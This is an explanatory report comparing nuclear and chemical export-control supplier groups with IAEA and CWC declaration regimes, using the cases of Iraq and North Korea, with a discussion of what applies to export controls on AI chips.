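# Supplier export-control groups and universal declaration regimes: which stopped illicit weapons procurement, and what carries over to AI chips

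## How do supplier groups differ from universal declaration regimes?

Since the 1970s governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons in two ways. The first is the supplier group, an informal, non-binding arrangement in which exporting states coordinate what they license for sale. The second is the universal declaration regime, a treaty system open to all states in which each member declares specified holdings and activities to an international body that may inspect them. Both have had to deal with illicit procurement, the buying of goods for a banned or secret programme by hiding the buyer, the use or the destination, as Iraq, Libya and North Korea all did. This history is now relevant to AI because the United States restricts exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, and some researchers have proposed an international registry of such chips.

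Much of the difficulty is that many of the goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. The same precision machine tool can serve a car factory or a weapons workshop. *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (Beck 2000) described the licensing official's job as a risk assessment, a guess at whether the buyer will use the item as promised or divert it.

### The path of a secret purchase

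Suppose a secret workshop wants such a machine tool, and the maker is in a country that belongs to a supplier group. The workshop cannot order under its own name, so it uses a middleman, who orders the tool for a front company, a firm set up to look like an ordinary customer. The maker ships the tool to a port in a third country, and someone forwards it from there to the workshop.

Iraq bought in much the same way. Beck and Gahlaut's *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, an essay from the eve of the 2003 invasion, describes shell companies, inconspicuous agents and roundabout routes for both money and cargo. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had bought most of the materials and technology for its weapons programmes, directly or through front companies, and that theft and smuggling had played a smaller part. This matters because a government normally has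 some chance to examine a purchase from a legitimate maker.

A supplier group works through its members' export licensing. The maker applies to its own government, where an official examines the item, the named buyer and the stated use, and may learn that another member has already turned the same buyer down. An item on the group's control list always needs a licence. For unlisted items, the official depends on a catch-all control, a rule that requires a licence when the exporter knows or is told that the item may serve a weapons programme. Either way, the official is judging an account that the middleman supplied. The exporting country has little control over the item once it ships. Beck reported in 2000 that only the United States regularly checked goods at their destination.

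Neither supplier groups nor universal declaration regimes have much control over goods in transit. Reitmann, writing for the European Leadership Network, points out that most states outside the main nuclear supplier group are small countries that export no nuclear-related goods, yet sensitive cargo passes through their ports. The network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan reportedly used more than 30 shipping points to move items and technology to Libya and North Korea. Customs officers in a transit port need legal grounds to open a crate and, usually, a tip.

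A declaration regime checks what the recipient country holds. The government tells an international body what it has and where, and inspectors compare that declaration with the stock they find. If material has gone missing from a declared plant, the accounts should show it. A workshop that the government never declared does not appear in the accounts, so inspectors need some other reason to go there. Nuclear accounts track uranium and plutonium, so they do not reveal a machine tool bought in secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers some trade, because exporting and importing countries both report their transfers of certain listed chemicals and inspectors can compare the two figures.

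### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, has 191 members, according to TAG24's *G7 nations discuss worries over Russian and Chinese nuclear build-up* (2026). The five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) commit to pursuing disarmament. The others renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV promises all members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article III.2 restricts that exchange by barring members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

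The first supplier group formed because Article III.2 left the equipment undefined. Fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list, according to the committee's own history in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026). The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members. The larger groups were formed after failures. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with the help of technology it had acquired for peaceful purposes, and seven supplier states met in London the next year to start what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Australia Group dates from 1985, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, according to its secretariat's entry in WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. Supplier groups and universal regimes have never been wholly separate. Since 1992 the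 NSG has made IAEA safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activities a condition for selling it specially designed nuclear goods. Every Australia Group participant belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*.

### Members, law and inspection

Supplier groups choose their members. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA published on behalf of the NSG, describes the group's rules. The NSG's 48 participating governments decide by consensus and consider, among other things, whether a candidate can supply the listed goods and has an export control law in force. India and Pakistan have applied and failed because they are outside the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

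Any state can join a universal declaration regime, but not all do. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 188 states without nuclear weapons at the end of 2024. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of a state's nuclear material under IAEA accounting and inspection, and an Additional Protocol, which widens what the state declares and where inspectors may go. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items and facilities (Energy Jobline, 2025).

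The treaty behind a universal declaration regime binds the states that join it, whereas a supplier group's guidelines bind nobody until a government writes them into national rules, which many do faithfully. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to match decisions that three supplier groups took in 2025, with additions that included some advanced computing chips. Once the list takes effect, EU exporters will need authorisation to export those chips.

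In a supplier group, national licensing and customs officers check transactions at the border. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna circulates its papers. Declaration regimes employ inspectors to examine what is inside a country. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. The equivalent body for chemical weapons is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

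The two differ most in what a violation means. In a supplier group, a company that ships a controlled item without a licence breaks its own country's law and may face prosecution, but a government breaks no law by licensing something its partners think it promised to withhold. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, and 32 of the NSG's 34 members at the time agreed that the shipment was inconsistent with Russia's commitments. According to Beck and Gahlaut, those members could only urge Moscow to stop.

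Under a declaration regime, the state itself commits the violation by making a false declaration, leaving something out or shutting inspectors out. The case can then go to the United Nations Security Council. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, with 23 votes in favour and Russia, China and Niger against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. Iran rejects the charge. A referral does not guarantee a penalty, and a state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, though Iran was still a member when La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reported the request.

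| System | Type | Start | Membership | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Supplier group | First met 1975 | 48 governments (2026) | Nuclear material and equipment; since 1992 also nuclear-related dual-use items |
| Australia Group | Supplier group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU (2025) | Chemicals, biological agents and related equipment |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Supplier group | 1996 | 42 states (2026) | Conventional arms and dual-use technology |
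| IAEA safeguards | Declaration regime | NPT in force 1970 | 191 states with agreements, 144 of them with Additional Protocols (June 2025) | Nuclear material and related activities |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declaration regime | In force 1997 | Nearly every state | Ban on chemical weapons; declaration of listed chemicals and plants |

The safeguards figures come from the IAEA, and the Australia Group figures come from its chair's statement, Australia Group (2025). The Wassenaar figures come from *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, who also says the arrangement began with 33 states. Another supplier group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers missiles.

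### The quarrel over the word "cartel"

The NSG denies critics' charge that supplier groups are cartels, which in economics means sellers who agree on prices or output to earn more. The IAEA circular states that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Most of its participants are also major importers of nuclear goods, which would be unusual for a sellers' cartel, and they must give suppliers the same assurances as outsiders do.

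Beck recorded a complaint from excluded developing countries that the United States and its allies use the groups to keep a monopoly on technology and hold back commercial rivals. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, made that complaint about the Australia Group in particular. Victor Mizin of Russia's foreign ministry also complained that the missile group was becoming an instrument of American foreign policy, although Russia belonged to it.

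The critics' better evidence concerns the value of membership. Beck himself used the phrase "export control cartel" when explaining why Brazil and Argentina wanted to join the missile group, and a spokesperson for Brazil's foreign ministry called membership a passport to technologies that other countries had mastered. If members gain access to technology, countries outside the group are presumably at a disadvantage. Suppliers also had a commercial interest from the start. The Zangger Committee aimed to set export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", so that no supplier could win orders by applying weaker checks. This protects members from being undercut, but to an outside buyer it looks like sellers agreeing on terms.

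Beck thought the suspicion of economic motives was unfounded. He noted that the US Department of Commerce refused only 329 of nearly 11,000 licence applications in 1998, about 3 percent, and that the loudest critics were often countries seeking goods for weapons programmes. The refusal rate deserves less weight than he gave it, because it covers one government and omits buyers who expected a refusal and never applied. The NSG's claim that almost all its members' refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards fits a security motive better, though the group gives no figures. Security probably explains most refusals, while commercial interest helps explain why members set common terms of sale and why other states want to join. The dispute matters in practice because the groups need cooperation from transit states outside them, and Reitmann counts UN General Assembly resolution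 76/234 among efforts to undermine confidence in export controls.

### Five tests

"Did it work?" is too blunt a question for either approach, because a system can fail to stop a purchase and still expose it. Five narrower questions allow a fairer comparison:

1. Did the system deny the goods? A refused licence counts only if the buyer also failed to get the item, or a workable substitute, somewhere else.
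2. Did it delay the programme? Beck and Gahlaut regard delay and higher cost as the main things export controls can achieve, since technical knowledge spreads too easily for them to end proliferation alone.
3. Did it detect the purchase, and early enough for anyone to act?
4. Did it identify those responsible? Finding a suspicious machine in a workshop is easier than naming the maker, the middleman and the official who paid.
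5. Did it help reverse the programme, so that the state gave up or destroyed what it had built?

Export controls did not stop Iraq from getting most of what it sought. Investigators traced many of the purchases, but only after a war gave them access to the country.

Scoring against these tests is difficult because some outcomes are hidden. A catch leaves a seized crate, a court file and perhaps a press conference. A deterred purchase leaves no trace, because the agent never made the call or the engineer settled for a worse design. A successful secret purchase leaves no public trace either until someone finds it, so the number of catches alone cannot show whether controls are improving. Suppose that agents attempt 40 illegal purchases in one year and officials catch 10. The next year, stricter licensing deters half the buyers, and officials catch 8 of the remaining 20. Outsiders see only that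 catches have fallen by a fifth, even though the share of attempts caught has risen from 25 to 40 percent and successful purchases have dropped from 30 to 12.

Inspection has the same limitation, since inspectors cannot observe when fear of inspection keeps a government from starting a programme. This limitation also makes sweeping claims of success hard to test. Beck and Gahlaut assert that North Korea, Iraq and Iran would have had still more dangerous weapons without the supplier groups. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The strongest evidence comes from countries whose records became available after a defeat, a prosecution or a decision to disarm. All of those countries had programmes, so the evidence overrepresents failures of prevention.

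## How do supplier groups restrict trade, and where do they leak?

A supplier group acts only through its members' export licensing, so its rules are meant to ensure that all member governments give the same buyer the same answer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) wrote most of its rules after a buyer had found a way around the previous ones, so its history also shows where such a system leaks.

### The control list

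The Zangger Committee completed the first common list of controlled nuclear goods in August 1974. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the list consisted of two memoranda, one on nuclear material and the other on equipment and non-nuclear material. Officials call it a trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the destination country. The list covers only goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use because Article III.2 of the NPT is limited to them.

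India had tested its device three months earlier. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) traces the plutonium to a Canadian reactor and American separation technology. India had stayed outside the NPT and refused international safeguards on its imported facilities, preferring separate arrangements with each supplier. The governments that met in London the next year therefore wanted stricter conditions of sale that suppliers outside the treaty would also accept. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) lists matching letters from eight governments on both sides of the Cold War, all dated 11 January 1978. The agency published the suppliers' guidelines as information circular INFCIRC/254, and they still carry that number.

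The group was then inactive until 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. During those years a buyer could avoid the trigger list by purchasing general industrial goods and using them to make the listed equipment at home. Iraq did this while a member of the NPT. In 1992 the NSG responded by adding a list of dual-use items. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the list at about 65 items and dates the new controls to 1 January 1993.

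The trigger list's entries are illustrative, so officials have to interpret them. The dual-use entries are exact and narrow, because a loose description of a machine tool would catch thousands of ordinary factory orders. As a result, a slightly less capable model falls outside the list. Lists also go out of date, and the NSG's full review of both, which began in 2010, took three years and produced 54 amendments. National law can add more delay, as Beck and Gahlaut found that some governments, including the United States, had taken as long as a year to write agreed changes into their own rules.

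### Licences and assurances

The exporter's government decides on each sale of a listed item. Beck imagines an American firm that fails to get a licence to sell to an Indian customer while a French rival gets one. Both governments could be following the rules, because the guidelines leave so much to judgement. The NSG adopted a principle in 1994 that a supplier should approve a nuclear sale only when it is satisfied that the goods would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer's country belongs to the NPT. But the members have no agreed list of suspect countries. Russia defended its nuclear cooperation with Iran on the ground that Iran was in good standing with the IAEA.

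For a trigger-list item, the supplier also needs an end-use assurance, a formal promise about how the recipient will use the goods. According to the NSG's account, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the recipient's government must make this promise. For the most sensitive goods, such as enrichment equipment and material usable in weapons, the government must also promise not to pass them to another country without the supplier's consent. Anyone who receives the goods later must give the same assurances.

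The supplier then has a government to hold responsible if the goods go missing. A dual-use sale more often relies on a statement from the company buying the goods, which gives very little assurance if that company is a front.

### Refusals and the no-undercut rule

Refusing an export achieves little if the buyer can place the same order in another country. Since 1992, an NSG government that refuses a dual-use export has been expected to send the other members a denial notice. Under the no-undercut rule, members undertake not to sell what another member has refused to sell, at least not without consulting it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the purpose is to allow other members to refuse the same request. The NSG's version requires only consultation, so the second government may still approve the sale after hearing the first one's reasons.

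Denial notices can also count against a whole country. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's current guidelines, members should be especially restrained in selling sensitive nuclear technology to a state if more than one member has an active denial notice against an organisation in that state.

All of this depends on governments reporting their refusals, which many were not doing around 2000. Beck and Gahlaut cite a report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which found that many NSG members had not reported any refusals. The United States had reported none of the 27 export licences it refused under the Australia Group's rules between 1996 and 2001. Nearly half the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had missed its reporting deadlines.

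Some governments had also advised companies informally to avoid suspect customers, without telling their partners. Such advice may stop a sale, but suppliers in other countries get no warning. These findings are more than twenty years old, so they are better evidence of how the rule can fail than of how often it fails today.

An older version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* let each supplier decide whether to apply the guidelines to unlisted goods. In 2004 the group's members adopted a common catch-all control, meant to give every government a legal basis for stopping such goods.

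This covers machine tools that aren't capable enough to be on the dual-use list, but only if someone already suspects the buyer. Otherwise the exporter might not apply for a licence, and no official will examine what looks like an ordinary industrial order.

### India, Pakistan and the charge of discrimination

The NSG decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule, but no member can block another's sale. The group's dealings with India and Pakistan have tested both parts of this arrangement.

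In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. The NSG's 1992 condition blocked this, because India had a weapons programme and did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In September 2008 the members agreed to an exception that allows sales to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. They noted that India had begun separating its civilian and military plants, had negotiated a safeguards agreement for the civilian ones, and had promised to sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The members also agreed to report their approved sales to one another.

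The agreement required inspections of the plants that received new trade. It also opened that trade to India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, without requiring India to give up its weapons.

Pakistan received no such exception, but China has supplied it with reactors. Gheorghe argues that these sales undermine the NSG's rule against selling nuclear technology to states outside the NPT. China has maintained that the sales are covered by an agreement it made with Pakistan before joining the NSG in 2004. According to Beck, Russia had earlier tried to justify nuclear cooperation with India by citing an old agreement. Other members can object, but a consensus decision against China would need China's consent.

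The rivalry has spread to decisions about membership. Gheorghe wrote in 2019 that the United States and Russia supported India's admission, while China opposed it and favoured Pakistan's.

States outside the NSG have long complained of discrimination, and they see the Indian exception as further evidence of it. They also object that suppliers meet in private and then impose conditions that other countries did not help set. The NSG answers that confidential meetings allow frank discussion and that it publishes its decisions. It also invites any government to adopt the guidelines without joining, but that offer is weak because a state that accepts it gains no rights or privileges in the group.

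A better reply is that the rule had support well beyond the suppliers. At the 1995 conference that reviewed and extended the NPT, the treaty's members, most of them not suppliers, endorsed safeguards on all nuclear activities as a condition of new supply. But the NSG waived this condition for India in 2008. A country that had renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear trade could reasonably ask why India got that access without renouncing them.

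### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a much stricter arrangement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. A member could veto another member's proposed export. Washington pressed for a longer control list than other members wanted, but the governments agreed on which countries the controls should target.

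After the Cold War that agreement no longer held. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on it in December 1995, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia, once the main target of the controls, joined the new group. Under Wassenaar, each government makes its own export decisions. Beck judged Wassenaar clearly the weakest of the supplier groups, because its members could not agree on which buyers were dangerous and many had surplus weapons or struggling arms factories.

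Any Wassenaar member can veto changes to the group's control list, though it can't veto another member's sale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in June 2026 that Russia has been vetoing new list entries in Wassenaar, the NSG and the missile group. Wassenaar's members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

Russia has an interest in blocking additions to the supplier groups' control lists, because EU sanctions forbid selling Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, which the EU bases largely on the groups' decisions. As National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains, each new entry on the EU list automatically widens the embargo.

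*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and that removing Russia would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Even without a dispute, adding an item to the control list can take up to three years. A Montenegrin government document also blames Russia for obstructing the admission of new members, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

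Like-minded governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Japan and others introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. That September the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, which gave governments a commercial reason to match the American rules. Eleven countries were eligible for at least some of the 24 technologies it covered.

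If EU members keep separate national lists, a company could move an item freely from a member state that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. To get round the veto, EU members jointly accepted commitments in May 2025 on the items Russia had blocked. The Commission added them to the common list that September, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reported.

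Another round of commitments followed in April 2026, and the updated EU list took effect on 20 November. The 2025 entries covered chips with a total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The new entries extend to data-centre chips rated at 1,600 or more if they have enough computing power for their area. They also cover more equipment for making advanced chips. Norway is outside the EU but will probably adopt the same additions, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

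Wassenaar still has some use. SIPRI notes that governments used its meetings to discuss the controls they later adopted on their own, and proposals to replace it have won little support. Its members also still reach consensus on some changes. The changes that the National Law Review attributes to the groups include looser thresholds for industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries. Its examples of tighter controls come from the Australia Group, which does not include Russia. One annual update is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view that loosening controls is now easier than tightening them in a group that includes Russia.

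The alternative relies on close cooperation with Washington, but in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments. SIPRI also warns that controls aimed at particular countries, such as US restrictions on chip exports to China, damage the groups' claim to apply the same rules to every buyer.

### Why more suppliers make restriction harder

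Gheorghe's theory explains why some periods have been better than others for this kind of control. She divides the nuclear market into states that want the technology, states that sell it and great powers that try to limit sales. Sellers compete for market share, so a buyer with several offers can press each seller for a lower price, better equipment and, most important for weapons, weaker conditions on use.

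In the 1950s India was good at playing nuclear suppliers against one another. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later made sure the Americans knew what the Soviet Union could offer. They also played Britain against France, and in 1955 obtained a British reactor design on better terms than the French had proposed.

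Romania did much the same in the 1960s and 1970s. Canada made it such a generous offer that the director general of Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!"

In this theory, a cartel works by getting sellers to insist on the same conditions, so the buyer cannot play them off against each other. The great powers have to organise it, which is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when there are several. Intense rivalry makes cooperation harder whether there are two great powers or many.

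Gheorghe tested the idea by tracing the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after 1990. South Africa later gave its weapons up. She expects acquisitions to rise sharply as the United States, China and Russia compete more intensely.

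The dates fit her theory, but they do not show how much the NSG contributed. The NPT had come into force only a few years before the slowdown began, and the NSG was inactive for most of the years from 1975 to 1990. Some of the restraint in her case studies came from direct American pressure. In 1976, for example, the Ford administration pressed France to abandon sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

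The controls also leaked. In 1978, the year the guidelines appeared, a French company agreed to sell Romania equipment for handling spent nuclear fuel, with less intrusive inspections than the United States wanted. Gheorghe writes that any cartel member can block a sale by opposing it. CoCom members had that veto, but NSG members do not, as Russia's fuel shipments to India in 2001 showed.

Her evidence is also less informative about illicit procurement than about open trade. She counts sales of whole facilities but not component parts, and she treats each exporting country as a single actor, reasoning that firms need their government's approval. Both simplifications leave out procurement agents, who buy parts from firms whose governments do not know who the real customer is.

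Accounts of Iraq seem to conflict. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, places Iraq among the latecomers that faced coordinated supplier restrictions, although Iraq's secret purchases largely succeeded. This may be because suppliers can refuse to sell a complete plant but still sell the parts in separate orders. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* is harsher, describing all the known cases of nuclear proliferation as export control failures.

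The number of sellers matters even when the buyer does no bargaining. Suppose that a buyer can approach n suppliers and that each refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one sells is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of selling to a buyer, the buyer's chance of finding at least one willing seller is about 65 percent with 10 suppliers and 98.5 percent with 40. To keep that chance at 10 percent with 40 suppliers, each would have to refuse about 99.7 percent of the time.

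The independence assumption leaves out the purpose of a supplier group, which is to use denial notices to make one refusal lead to others. If every supplier copied the first one's decision, the buyer's chance would stay at 10 percent however many suppliers there were. Real groups fall between independence and full copying, because members fail to send notices or consult and then sell anyway.

Competition can also lead suppliers to loosen their controls. Beck observed that exporters lobby for this by arguing that a foreign rival will fill the order if they cannot. As the number of suppliers grows, each may become less willing to refuse, and the 0.9 in the example would then be too high.

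The example also assumes that every supplier is equally likely to refuse, whereas a buyer will look for the weakest one. If 39 out of 40 suppliers always refuse and the last always sells, the average refusal rate is 97.5 percent, but a buyer who finds the last supplier succeeds every time. But each approach is risky because a suspicious company may alert the authorities, so few agents could safely try all 40.

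The number of weak points is hard to estimate. According to CSIS, fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, and nearly 150 have weak oversight. Many of those 150 make none of the specialised goods, so they are at most transit points. But the number of dual-use suppliers outside the groups is growing, and China, which belongs to the NSG, is still outside Wassenaar. Its application to join in the 2000s stalled because members were worried about its proliferation record.

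## Can IAEA safeguards find what a state has not declared?

Once goods have shipped, IAEA inspectors have to find out whether a state is using them in a secret nuclear programme. They have to judge both whether the state's declaration is accurate (correctness) and whether it covers everything (completeness). Until the 1990s the agency concentrated on correctness, and Iraq took advantage of that.

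### How the accounts work

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a common model, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which officials usually call INFCIRC/153, after its document number. The state first submits an initial report listing its nuclear material and where it is. South Africa sent its report about six weeks after its agreement took effect in September 1991. Inspectors then visit to check what a state has reported. The state and the agency divide the country's nuclear plants into accounting areas, and operators record everything that enters or leaves each area.

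*Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) describes the three kinds of report the state sends from then on. An inventory change report covers movements such as deliveries and shipments. A physical inventory listing records what the operator finds when measuring everything in the area, and a material balance report reconciles those results with the books. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it.

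The central calculation is the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 140 kg left, but the operator measures 138 kg. The 2 kg difference is unaccounted for, but that doesn't prove that anyone took it, because material sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. The difference can even be negative, meaning that the operator measured more plutonium than the plant should have.

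To decide how large a loss matters, the agency uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive device. It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
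| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Measurement error makes these goals harder to reach at large plants. Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the smallest loss they can detect this reliably is about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the balance. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, they need a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 kg.

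If the standard deviation of the measurement error is 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through the plant, inspectors can reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity, about 8 kg, only when the plant handles no more than about 240 kg a year. At a plant that handles 1,000 kg a year, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be 33 kg, or about four significant quantities. More frequent measurement lets inspectors detect smaller losses, and seals and cameras give them evidence that doesn't depend on weighing.

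Nuclear material accounting does not help find an undeclared plant, because the plant's material is missing from all four terms of the equation, so the equation still balances. Even when inspectors find a diversion, safeguards agreements do not require them to work out who was responsible, so accounting does little to identify a buyer or a middleman.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s, and inspectors checked the material it declared. It still ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without their noticing. Jacques Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, acknowledged this in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) and blamed a general belief among governments that NPT members would keep their promises. Governments therefore expected the agency to verify declarations and gave it little means of detecting deception.

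Much of Iraq's secret nuclear work began at a site that inspectors visited regularly. A former safeguards official said in an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, that every part of the programme started at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre south of Baghdad. Inspectors had access to only four locations there. Iraq later built dedicated sites elsewhere, including an enrichment plant at Tarmiya and a weapons development centre at Al Atheer.

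Neither system fully covered the purchases for these sites. Some of the sellers were companies in West Germany and other NSG countries, but the group did not yet control many of the goods. The IAEA had no routine access to export records. An exporting government might therefore know about a few suspicious orders and the inspectors might know the research centre, but nobody was responsible for combining that information.

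That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council's resolution 687 required Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq first denied having any prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted to the material the IAEA already knew about and to peaceful research at Tuwaitha, according to weapons inspector David Kay in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

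Meanwhile, Iraq was stripping enrichment equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and hiding it, according to an account republished by the Federation of American Scientists. After a confrontation with inspectors at Falluja, Iraq sent a revised declaration on 7 July 1991. In the accompanying letter, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry later quoted, Iraq still referred to a "peaceful nuclear programme".

Baute credits several methods with uncovering the rest. Inspectors arrived unannounced, so Iraqi officials had less time to move things. The inspectors also wiped surfaces and sent the cloths to laboratories, which looked for tiny particles of nuclear material. Other governments supplied intelligence, and the team studied what Iraq had bought in the 1980s.

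These methods had exposed the broad extent of the programme before Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over many documents on centrifuges and weapons development. It also gave details of an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel.

The inspectors also learned more about Iraq's buying methods than anyone has about those of other secret programmes. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Iraq was the only country to have described its methods in detail, and the inspectors checked its account against the records of suppliers, trade authorities and intelligence services. Even then, they needed documents to get honest answers. According to an IAEA briefing circulated by the United Nations (1997), Iraqi officials first denied that their main intelligence service had taken part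 in the secret buying, then said its part had been very small after inspectors showed them Iraq's own papers.

By early 1994 the agency had nearly finished destroying, removing or disabling the prohibited equipment and material in Iraq, a job for which the Security Council had allowed 45 days. In March 2003 it told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Other investigators could check this conclusion after the invasion, and Baute reported in 2004 that they had found nothing to contradict it, though he is naturally inclined to praise his own office. So inspectors can judge well whether a state has declared everything, at least when they have years of experience in the country and unusually broad access.

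### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared a small amount of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, and it let inspectors sample the plutonium and the waste.

The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and it changes as the material ages, so a laboratory can test the history a state gives for its plutonium. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, about two months after inspections began. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

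Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't match (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more waste to go with the declared plutonium, and more plutonium to go with the declared waste. The analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

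Waste was easier to look for than plutonium. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating 5 kg of hidden plutonium would therefore leave about 1,000 cubic metres of waste, which needs a proper storage site.

The agency had identified two possible sites, both at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials visit one of them, a building that looked like a single-storey military store. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Later pictures showed that North Korea had covered the second site with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The images came from the United States, according to an account on a United Nations website.

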